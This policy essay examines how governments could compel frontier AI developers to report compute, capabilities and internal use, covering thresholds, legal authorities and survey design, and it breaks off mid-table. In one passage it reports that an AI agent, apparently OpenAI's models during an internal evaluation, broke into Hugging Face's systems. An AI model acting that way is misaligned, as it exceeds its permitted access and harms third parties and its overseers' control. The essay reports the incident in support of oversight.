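# Measuring AI capabilities and internal AI use through compulsory surveys of firms

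## What a compulsory firm survey is and why governments want one for AI

A compulsory firm survey is a set of questions that the law requires companies to answer, with a penalty for refusing or lying. Statistical offices have long used these surveys to learn what firms produce, how many people they employ and what they invest. When governments began asking about artificial intelligence (AI), they wanted to know how many ordinary businesses used it. Some officials and legislators now also want regular reports from the few companies that build the most capable AI models, covering how much computing power the companies use, what their models can do, and how much of the companies' own work the models have taken over.

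### Two kinds of survey

An adoption survey is an official survey asking businesses across the economy whether and how they use AI. The US Census Bureau runs one every two weeks and reworded its AI question in November 2025. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37%. The bureau is estimating a proportion of a very large population, so any one firm's answer hardly affects the result.

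Such a survey is close to useless for learning about the companies that make the models, because the bureau's core question is whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a dentist whose receptionist drafts letters with a chatbot can both truthfully answer yes.

The second kind of survey goes to the handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and asks much more detailed questions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives examples, such as how long a developer's models generally work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation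 (ARI), would have each developer file confidential quarterly answers about the automation of its research and report any material change within four business days.

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency and incident reporting for these companies, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A duty to file a report falls short of a survey, in which every firm answers the same questions. California requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of the risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about the models developers should disclose.

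### Compute, chip-hours and internal deployment

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Training produces a model, and inference is running a finished model to get answers from it.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Lawmakers and advocates use this measure to decide which companies a rule should cover. ARI's proposal, for example, would apply to a company that has begun or finished a training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI concedes that the amount of arithmetic is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, since better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it.

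A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, often the "H100-equivalent", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 28 million H100-hours if every chip worked at full speed. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the run would take more chip-hours than this, and two developers with identical FLOP totals may have used quite different numbers of chip-hours. FLOP is suited to measuring the size of a training run, and chip-hours to measuring everything else a developer does with its chips, including experiments, serving customers and running models for its own staff.

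That last activity is internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own models inside the company, whether or not outsiders can also use them. Some writers, including Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use the term only for models that outsiders cannot use.

### Surveys, inspections, tests and voluntary publication

A survey relies on the company's own answers, while an inspection sends officials to look for themselves. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data. Some American legislators want something similar for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

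A government can also test a model itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with developers that let it evaluate models before their public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web reported in May that the agreements were voluntary, had no basis in statute and gave the government no power to block a model. But by August, according to ARI, the administration was regularly preventing releases without specifying its criteria.

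A test of this kind gives direct evidence of what one model can do on the day of the test, but not of how many chips ran that model last month or whether anyone reviewed the code it wrote. An inspector could find out, but inspections require considerable expert staff and access. A survey needs less of both, can be repeated every quarter and can cover the whole company, but it relies on the company to report accurately. ARI wants filings, examinations and tests together, partly because each can catch a failure that the others miss. Tests can show that a model passed a danger threshold while its developer did nothing, and examiners can find that a developer never ran the tests it promised.

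Voluntary publication comes closest to a survey in content. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives detailed figures on how far AI had sped up the company's own research, with a candid account of their limits. But OpenAI chose what to measure, over what period and by what method, and it can stop publishing whenever it likes. OpenAI argues that it and other companies should be required to track such progress publicly.

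Outside audits under a voluntary agreement fall somewhere in between. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) says the agreement keeps the United States on a self-regulatory framework. The companies have made a promise but have no legal duty to answer any particular question.

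### Why governments want reports from developers

AI models now do a large part of the work inside the companies that build them. Until June 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the agents could finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but still failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

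These numbers bear on public decisions, including what companies should have to report, whether the law should require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds as the pace of AI progress changes (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of building and improving AI, could bring medical and other benefits sooner. It could also bring dangerous abilities before the safeguards against them, or produce more work than the remaining humans can check. Most of the existing evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Chan and colleagues argue that nobody knows how directly higher benchmark scores translate into faster research in a company, and that there is little data on how often AI errors escape human review.

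AI developers hold the evidence that would settle such questions. When a company sells a model, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper observe that a model used only inside the company produces none of these signals. Companies can use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has unusually strong hacking abilities. It was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

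On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models, one of them unreleased, had done it during an internal evaluation. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the incident proves the rules on sharing information need to improve.

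Compute can shift inside a company just as invisibly. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week the compute going to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers appear to have used most of the freed chips for other models, so the total barely changed. Outside observers could not have seen this shift, and neither could an official who asked only how much compute the company had used that quarter.

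Voluntary disclosure will probably not fill the gap, because developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Charnock and colleagues note that disclosing how a company divides its compute could expose its research strategy, and that news of a big shift towards internal use might push competitors to race. A confidential, compulsory survey avoids much of this problem, since every developer has to answer and no competitor sees the answers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026, in *Fortune*) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules.

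Kahn's article also shows how easily such figures can be misreported. OpenAI had compared the agents' running time with human working time, but the article said the agents produced "more than three days of research output" for each human day. That is a much stronger claim, since an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful.

### Four ways a survey goes wrong

The survey can have poor coverage because it goes to the wrong list of firms. According to Kwon and Casper, California keeps no register of the developers its law applies to, so a company that crossed the threshold without announcing it might never receive the questions.

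Nonresponse is a firm's failure to answer either the whole survey or a single question. For example, a developer might return the form on time but leave blank the number of chip-hours its own staff used.

Measurement error is the gap between a firm's answer and the true value. Its most common unintentional cause is that firms interpret the same question differently. For example, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. A rival that counted only its scientists would report a different ratio of agent work to human work even if the two companies operated identically.

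The remaining danger is strategic misreporting, in which a firm shades or falsifies an answer for its own benefit. A developer whose latest training run used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP might report 0.9 × 10²⁶ to stay below the threshold for further reporting. Lies are also a kind of measurement error, but unlike misunderstandings, they can't be fixed by clearer wording.

Adoption surveys have a further source of error that surveys of frontier developers escape. A statistical office that questions only a sample of firms will be somewhat off by chance, depending on which firms it happened to draw. For a simple random sample the typical size of this sampling error is

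√[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

where *p* is the share of firms that use AI, *n* the number of firms in the sample and *N* the number in the whole economy. With a share of 20% and a sample of 10,000 out of several million, the result is about 0.4 percentage points. If the government questions every firm on its list, *n* equals *N*, the second fraction is zero, and the sampling error vanishes.

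This helps a survey of six developers, but with so few firms, each missing or wrong answer matters more. Suppose six companies use 100, 80, 60, 30, 20 and 10 million chip-hours on internal work, 300 million in all. If the largest does not answer, a third of the total is missing. If it misreads the question and reports double, the total comes out a third too high. In an adoption survey of 10,000 firms, one wrong answer moves the result by a hundredth of a percentage point, and some mistakes cancel out. Statisticians can also estimate a missing bakery's answers from those of similar bakeries, but no other company is much like the largest AI developer.

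A reliable answer would have to mean the same thing across developers and from one quarter to the next, even as models and tools change. Officials would also need a way to check it against information the developer does not control.

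## Choosing what to measure and which firms must answer

A compulsory survey should include a question if an official would act differently depending on the answer. Proposals for overseeing AI developers mostly concern three decisions: when to test a model, when to require safeguards, and when to warn that AI is advancing faster than the rules can be updated.

### From decisions to questions

In early December Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a licensing regime that would require government approval before any advanced model is released. The regulator would need to know weeks ahead which models were coming so that it could prepare to test them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, reason that if evaluators need four weeks to set up, developers have to give notice at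 least four weeks before the model is finished. They suggest that developers give a first notice when they decide how to divide their chips, typically three to four weeks before training begins, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final.

A quarterly form can serve this purpose only if it covers firms' plans. The US Commerce Department's proposal for compulsory reports (Federal Register, 2024) covered training runs planned for the next six months. On a useful form, firms would report the expected dates and FLOP of each large run and the date when staff will start using the model, which may be long before any release.

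For safeguards, the useful facts are what a model can do and when the developer found out. ARI wants every developer's published safety framework to name the test results or model behaviour that require the company to respond. A survey can then ask whether any model has produced those results or behaved that way, on what date, and what the company did next.

To warn about the pace of AI progress, officials need measurements over time. IFP proposes that they define in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too risky. If a developer crossed one of these thresholds, officials would consider shifting chips and researchers towards safety work or serving customers. Possible measures include how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, and how often people review AI's work. But IFP also notes that even full automation might only sustain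 the current pace of progress. Measuring automation alone therefore can't show whether progress is accelerating, so a survey also has to cover how fast the developer's models are improving.

The 2024 proposal shows how much a survey's purpose shapes its questions. Commerce wanted to know whether the defence industry could rely on these models, so it proposed asking about training plans, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests. The proposal did not cover the automation of research.

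### Four tests for a question

A good question asks for something the company already records, has only one meaning, has an answer that an outsider could check, and bears on a decision. California's AI law sets similar standards for deciding which companies it covers. Officials who recommend changes to its definitions must consider whether a company can tell early that the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws).

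Questions that companies can answer from existing records cost less to comply with and get more reliable answers, since a company that has never measured something will have an engineer guess. Developers record a great deal about their chips, as OpenAI's account of the August shift away from Astra-class models shows. If no records exist for an important question, the regulator can announce it a quarter or two in advance so that companies start keeping them.

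Several common ideas for questions do badly on one test or another:

| Possible question | Already recorded? | One meaning? | Can an outsider check? | Would a decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date and size of the next large training run | Yes, in chip budgets | Mostly, once the form defines a "run" | Partly, from data-centre records | Yes: when to schedule tests |
| Share of chip-hours used by AI agents working alone | Chip use yes, human steering perhaps not | Only with a strict definition of "alone" | Yes, from usage logs | Yes: when to warn about pace |
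| Whether a model crossed the developer's own danger threshold | Yes, in test reports | Within one company, though thresholds differ | Yes, by repeating the test | Yes: when to require safeguards |
| Hours of human research that AI's work was worth | Rarely | No | No | Possibly |
| Researchers' impressions of how much AI helps | Only if the company polls its staff | No | No | Seldom by itself |

ARI would also build its filings on measures that an auditor can verify and accept companies' own estimates, such as "researcher-equivalent hours", only as a supplement. The estimates are still worth having because chip-hours measure effort, and a company could double the chip-hours it gives to agents without gaining anything.

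A survey question about dangerous abilities could pass all four tests and still give developers a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties in a model would have this effect. ARI proposes that no developer face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. The form should also ask which tests the company ran and when, to distinguish companies that found nothing from those that did not look.

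### Whether to compel the answers

ARI and IFP want outsiders to learn much the same things about the automation of AI research, but they disagree about whether the law should require companies to reveal them.

ARI argues that disclosure must be "mandatory and uniform" because companies hold the evidence on whether automated research will keep accelerating or stall, and they have reasons to keep it private. It adds that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so time to set up a reporting system is running out. Under ARI's proposal, filings would stay confidential apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and companies could correct honest mistakes without penalty.

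IFP wants the companies to publish far more: how they divide their compute, how often people intervene in AI's work, and how far their internal models outperform the public ones. But it recommends against a legal mandate for this information. It does want Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to report incidents and publish both their plans for managing risk and the documents that set out how their models should behave. It even approves of a provision in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, that would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of internal use. It objects to compulsion only for the research data, probably because it wants any policy in this area to impose little burden if the danger proves small and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

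Publication would let outside experts examine and debate the numbers, whereas a confidential filing reaches a few officials who may lack the time or skill to interpret it. However, IFP's own history of the industry suggests that voluntary disclosure is unreliable. OpenAI described the design and training data of its GPT-3 model in 2020, and Google published detailed findings on how compute improves models in 2022. Public disclosure has since become minimal. IFP hopes that employees and industry bodies will revive the practice, but research automation is now among the most commercially valuable things a developer could describe, which gives developers a reason to keep it secret. IFP's proposed thresholds would also need figures that are comparable across companies, and voluntary reports rarely provide them. A short compulsory form, supplemented by voluntary publication, seems better than voluntary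 publication alone.

Industry's main objection in 2024 was the amount of work reporting would take. The Commerce Department had estimated 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents and expected to cover at most 15 companies, which comes to about 333 hours each. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) replied that this "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said a report would need the people who run the chips, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand, along with lawyers for all of them. Both groups asked for less frequent reports. The Chamber wanted them annually, and CCIA wanted them once or twice a year.

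The 333 hours is the minimum per company, though the Chamber read it as the maximum. If only five companies had to report, the same 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 each. Even so, the sums are small for firms of this size. If the 333-hour figure were ten times too low and each hour cost $300, a company would spend about $1 million a year on the survey, or 1% of the $100 million in annual training costs that brings a developer under ARI's plan. The attention of a few senior engineers is scarcer than money, and a form limited to existing records uses less of it. CCIA also sensibly suggested saving time by letting a company that has already reported a model or cluster confirm that nothing has changed.

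Annual reports would be too slow. OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in working time within a single summer, and an annual form might not have revealed this until the following spring. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* argued that even the quarterly reports proposed in 2024 might miss a sudden breakthrough, so officials should be able to request extra ones. ARI's proposed duty to report material changes within four business days would cover such breakthroughs without lengthening the regular form.

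The objection about trade secrets is harder to dismiss, since figures on compute can reveal a company's research strategy. IFP answers that the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the general science, and that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs the commercial harm. It would still withhold details of real breakthroughs. This argument supports a confidential survey better than it supports publication. CCIA was right, though, to object to Commerce's plan to collect the information by email.

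Not all of industry opposes compulsion, either. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed compulsory outside reviews, which are more intrusive than a questionnaire.

### Four ways to draw the line

Lawmakers have tried to identify frontier developers by spending, revenue, the compute used in a training run and the size of the computing cluster a company owns. Most rules combine two of these.

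| Trigger | Example | Who slips through | Who gets caught needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act: a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Makers of efficient models | Makers of ordinary models, as compute gets cheaper |
| Compute and spending | ARI: a 10²⁶ FLOP run and $100 million a year on training | A big spender whose models each stay under 10²⁶ | Few |
| Compute and revenue | California: 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in annual revenue for the strictest duties | A rich laboratory that sells little | Few |
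| Cluster size | Commerce, 2024: 10²⁰ operations a second | A developer that rents its chips or spreads them across sites | Cloud companies that train nothing |

Commerce used the cluster test alongside a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a cluster of 10²⁰ operations a second is about 100,000 H100s. It could finish a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 12 days at full speed, or five weeks at a third of that speed. The cluster test therefore covered companies that could soon train a frontier model, whether or not they had said they would.

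Revenue is the least suitable criterion for choosing which firms must answer a survey of internal use. California requires only "large" developers, those with over $500 million in revenue, to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. A developer funded by investors rather than revenue could use its best model only internally and not have to send any summaries. The threshold reflects politics more than any theory of risk. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's drafters raised it from $100 million to address opponents' concerns.

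### Why training compute is a weakening signal

Compute became the usual trigger for good reasons. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that training a large model requires it, that developers can estimate it beforehand and outsiders can verify it afterwards, and that only wealthy companies can afford much of it. The article recommends using compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but also explains why it is becoming a worse filter.

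Better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, according to research the article cites. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because four doublings make a factor of 16. Techniques applied after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, add further gains for little extra compute. Many improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase.

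Models can also do better by computing for longer when they answer, as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that the era of ever-larger pretraining runs is ending, with serious consequences for rules written on the assumption that it would continue.

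The compute threshold also covers a growing number of models. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that no model had crossed 10²⁶ operations when the Biden administration chose the number in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies covered would grow more slowly, because one company may make dozens of models. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds could miss strong models and also burden open-source projects.

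Lowering the threshold would fix the first problem and worsen the second. Erben and colleagues would use compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to match a fixed level of ability, with a review twice a year. They would raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. One method they consider is setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that it rises as the largest runs grow. This would keep the list short, but a company planning a run could no longer be sure whether it would exceed the threshold. Officials could reduce this uncertainty by fixing the number for six months at a time.

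### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which firms are covered by their spending rather than by their models. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of leading companies, which they put at five to ten in the United States, to change more slowly than the models do. They also doubt that anyone can define a "new model" when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones.

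Their argument is even stronger for a survey than for safety rules. Chip-hours, staff and human review belong to a company, and a form that collected them model by model would miss any that weren't tied to a particular model. A hundred small models working as a team might do more of a company's research than its largest one. Surveying the company as a whole also avoids having to decide what counts as a model.

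In a May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed covering developers that either spent $100 million a year on compute for frontier training or earned $500 million from AI. Its later blueprint requires both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs, so a company could spend $3 billion a year on models that each used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and never receive the survey form.

A sensible survey rule would cover any company that either has trained or plans to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or spends above a set amount on AI research and development. Requiring only one of these criteria may bring in too many companies, but the extra ones would face only some paperwork, whereas a licensing regime that covers too many companies can delay their products. Those with nothing to report could say so in a line, as Commerce's proposal allowed. The regulator should also be able to add a company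 by name, much as the EU's AI Office can classify a model as a systemic risk when it falls below the compute threshold. Companies just over a threshold could get a shorter form. The FRONTIER Act already sets duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### Affiliates, rented chips, foreign firms and copied models

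A company could try to escape a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Three subsidiaries spending $400 million each would all fall below a $1 billion threshold, though together they would spend $1.2 billion. To prevent this, California counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, meaning anyone who controls it, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that banking and labour law have long dealt with such splitting, and that it would be obvious among so few firms. The group total should determine only which firms must answer the survey. A conglomerate that also runs a search engine, for example, should not have to report the chips it uses to rank advertisements.

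The survey also needs a rule for rented compute, because the company that owns the chips and the company that uses them may both report them. A training threshold should apply to the company that uses the chips. Companies should report chip-hours separately for chips they own and use, chips they rent from others and chips they rent out. Otherwise, a government adding up the forms would count a rented data centre twice. Separate figures would also let it compare the renter's figure with the owner's.

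Foreign developers are the largest gap. Commerce's proposal applied to American citizens and residents, people in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It therefore covered a British branch of an American company but not a Chinese company training in China, and it was unclear whether it covered a separate British subsidiary. If the Chinese company rented a large American cluster, the cluster's owner would have to report the hardware, but not necessarily what the tenant did with it. California's definition of a developer doesn't depend on nationality, though it is unclear whether the state could make a foreign company answer. IFP would rely on the intelligence agencies, rather than a survey, for information about Chinese developers. An American survey therefore can't measure the pace of AI progress worldwide, and the agency running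 it should state which companies its published totals leave out.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, gets around nearly every threshold. The copy can inherit much of the original's ability for a fraction of the compute. A survey of developers still catches models that a developer distils from its own, because the company is already on the list, but an outsider that distils them may be too small to meet any trigger. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but according to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 removed that language. Adding the original's training compute to the copy's would catch more distilled models. But an outsider seldom knows how much compute went into a competitor's model, and a small firm that used a few thousand of its answers could be classed as a frontier developer.

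Maldonado wants the US government to define the frontier by what models can do, and ARI would eventually move to such a definition. Someone would then have to test a model before anyone knew whether its maker had to answer the survey. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to dangerous models developed behind the frontier. The regulator could test suspiciously capable models already on the market and add their makers to the list of respondents by name. It would find them only after release, which is too late for a notice before training but soon enough for the next quarter's form.

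## Finding the legal power to compel answers

A compulsory survey needs a law that obliges firms to answer. The United States already has one that could support a survey of frontier developers, and the government used it for that purpose in January 2024. The state and European laws that now target these companies mostly require only summaries and incident reports, not answers to a fixed set of questions.

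### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls, runs the surveys.

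Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who receives a BIS survey, including universities, charities and state governments as well as companies, to return a "complete and adequate" response by the deadline. A firm that gives a total where the survey requested a breakdown has not complied. Private non-disclosure agreements do not excuse a recipient from answering, so a developer could not use a secret contract with its cloud company as grounds for refusing to describe the chips it rents. Extensions rarely exceed two weeks, and requesting one does not suspend the deadline.

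If a company still doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Lying to a federal agency is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but a court order and the possibility of prison are serious threats.

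The power has limits. BIS must first establish that a survey serves the purposes of the Act and does not duplicate adequate data from another authoritative source. It may excuse firms with no physical presence in the United States, which would exempt many foreign developers. Section 705 also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it, so it is an unreliable basis for a series of measurements meant to run for decades.

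Part 702 sets no limit on how often BIS can survey firms. In practice, its surveys have been one-off studies of a single industry. According to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), BIS conducted one on artificial intelligence as early as 1994.

### The 2024 proposal

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to continually collect information from companies building "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024. It described that survey as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). That September, BIS published the proposed rule discussed earlier, which would make the survey permanent, in the Federal Register.

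A company with a training run or cluster above the thresholds, or plans for one, would notify BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete response and 7 days to answer any request for clarification. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

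The proposal listed the topics that BIS had to ask about, but added that the questions "may not be limited to" these. BIS could therefore have started asking about AI research automation, which wasn't on the list, without writing a new rule. With such open-ended questions, companies couldn't have known in advance which records to keep.

Bullock read the public comments and found that no leading developer opposed compulsory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, tighter definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI stayed available.

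The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group outside the industry, raised the fundamental objection that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law, which the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes only loosely related to military production. President George H. W. Bush similarly complained when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992 that peacetime surveys under section 705 would intrude on American businesses.

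Bullock replies that nothing in the Act prevents continuous surveys, and that its definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have also used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of semiconductor companies. He quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who expected controversy over using section 705 on AI companies but thought the authority "strong".

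Bullock seems right about the text. His historical examples are weaker evidence because they rely on other parts of the Act. They show that "national defence" is a broad term, but not how far the power to ask questions extends. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act, so a court might ask how the government could use the answers under the Act. Commerce argued that it needed the information to decide whether to stimulate the development of these models or support particular types. On that reasoning, a question about how much research AI agents do is easy to defend, because it measures what an industry can produce. A question about whether a model has escaped its developer's control is harder to justify this way, although Commerce did argue that the armed forces need to know whether the models they rely on are safe.

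No court had to decide the legal question because President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, and the quarterly reports never began. Bullock had expected the reporting requirements to survive unless the next administration changed course.

The revocation cancelled an instruction to use the power, but the power comes from the statute. Commerce exercises it under a separate 2012 order, Executive Order 13603, and Part 702 was in place long before the AI proposal. BIS could therefore send developers another one-off survey without a new rule, as it did in January 2024. For compulsory quarterly reports, BIS would be safer writing a rule again and spelling out the purpose.

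### The Census Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission

The Census Bureau has far more experience with compulsory business surveys. Title 13 of the US Code requires firms to answer the economic census, held every five years, and the bureau's main annual surveys. The statute set the fine for refusing at $500, and a later sentencing law raised it to a few thousand dollars. The statute's fine for a deliberately false answer is up to $10,000.

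Most of the bureau's more frequent surveys are voluntary, including the fortnightly one with the AI question. For surveys between censuses, Title 13's penalties apply only to the kinds of question that the censuses contain, and publishing every two weeks leaves little time to pursue refusals. One exception is the Quarterly Financial Report, which collects company accounts and is compulsory because Congress gave it its own section in Title 13.

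A compulsory quarterly survey of AI developers would probably need a similar section, since no economic census has asked about chip-hours. Title 13 also bars the bureau from passing a company's answers to a regulator, so the public can learn about the economy from Census surveys, but an official can't use them to find out which developer's model needs testing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to file special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act without suspecting them of any offence. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Such orders suit a single detailed study of a few firms, and unlike the Census Bureau, the FTC has enforcement powers of its own. However, its remit is competition and consumer protection, and questions about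 dangerous capabilities would be hard to fit within it.

### Clearance for the form

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency with the legal power to compel answers still needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before putting the same questions to ten or more people or firms. The agency normally publishes its plan for 60 days of public comment, revises it, and sends it to OMB while the public has another 30 days to comment. OMB then gives the form a control number, valid for up to three years. The Commerce proposal acknowledged that nobody has to answer a form without a valid number, and that the government can't penalise anyone who ignores such a form.

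The country has perhaps six frontier developers, but relying on that number to stay under ten respondents and avoid the process would be risky. OMB's regulations presume that a survey of all or most of an industry reaches at least ten respondents, and they treat any reporting duty in a general rule as if it did.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical office, tried a different short cut in early 2024 to find out how much electricity cryptocurrency miners were using. It requested emergency clearance, which the Act allows when, for example, the delay of the normal process would probably cause public harm. The EIA cited a rise of about 50% in the price of Bitcoin over three months, which would encourage more mining, and the strain that cold weather was putting on the electricity grid. OMB approved the request on 26 January, the same day that BIS sent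 out its AI survey, and the EIA told 82 mining companies that they had to file monthly reports.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued in federal court in Waco on 22 February (*Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*). Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary restraining order the next day, concluding that the miners were likely to show that the EIA had not justified an emergency. About a week later the EIA settled. It dropped the survey, agreed to destroy the answers it had received, and promised to start again with a 60-day notice.

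The dispute was about procedure, and the court did not rule that the government had no right to ask miners about electricity. An agency rushing to survey AI developers could lose in the same way, particularly if the only emergency it could cite was a general sense that AI was moving fast. The best protection is to get a core form approved well before anyone needs it, along with a short supplementary form for sudden developments.

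BIS planned to run the AI reports under a standing clearance that covers all its industrial surveys, and told the public that the extra paperwork required no change to that clearance. This would have saved months, but it would have put a permanent quarterly filing under an approval BIS normally uses for occasional studies. A company looking for grounds to sue might well have challenged that mismatch first.

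### California, New York and the European Union

Laws written specifically for frontier AI developers avoid arguments over whether a Korean War-era law covers AI. They differ a good deal in what they let a government ask.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report about internal use | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk | The same | A high-level safety framework |
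| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly | When the framework changes |
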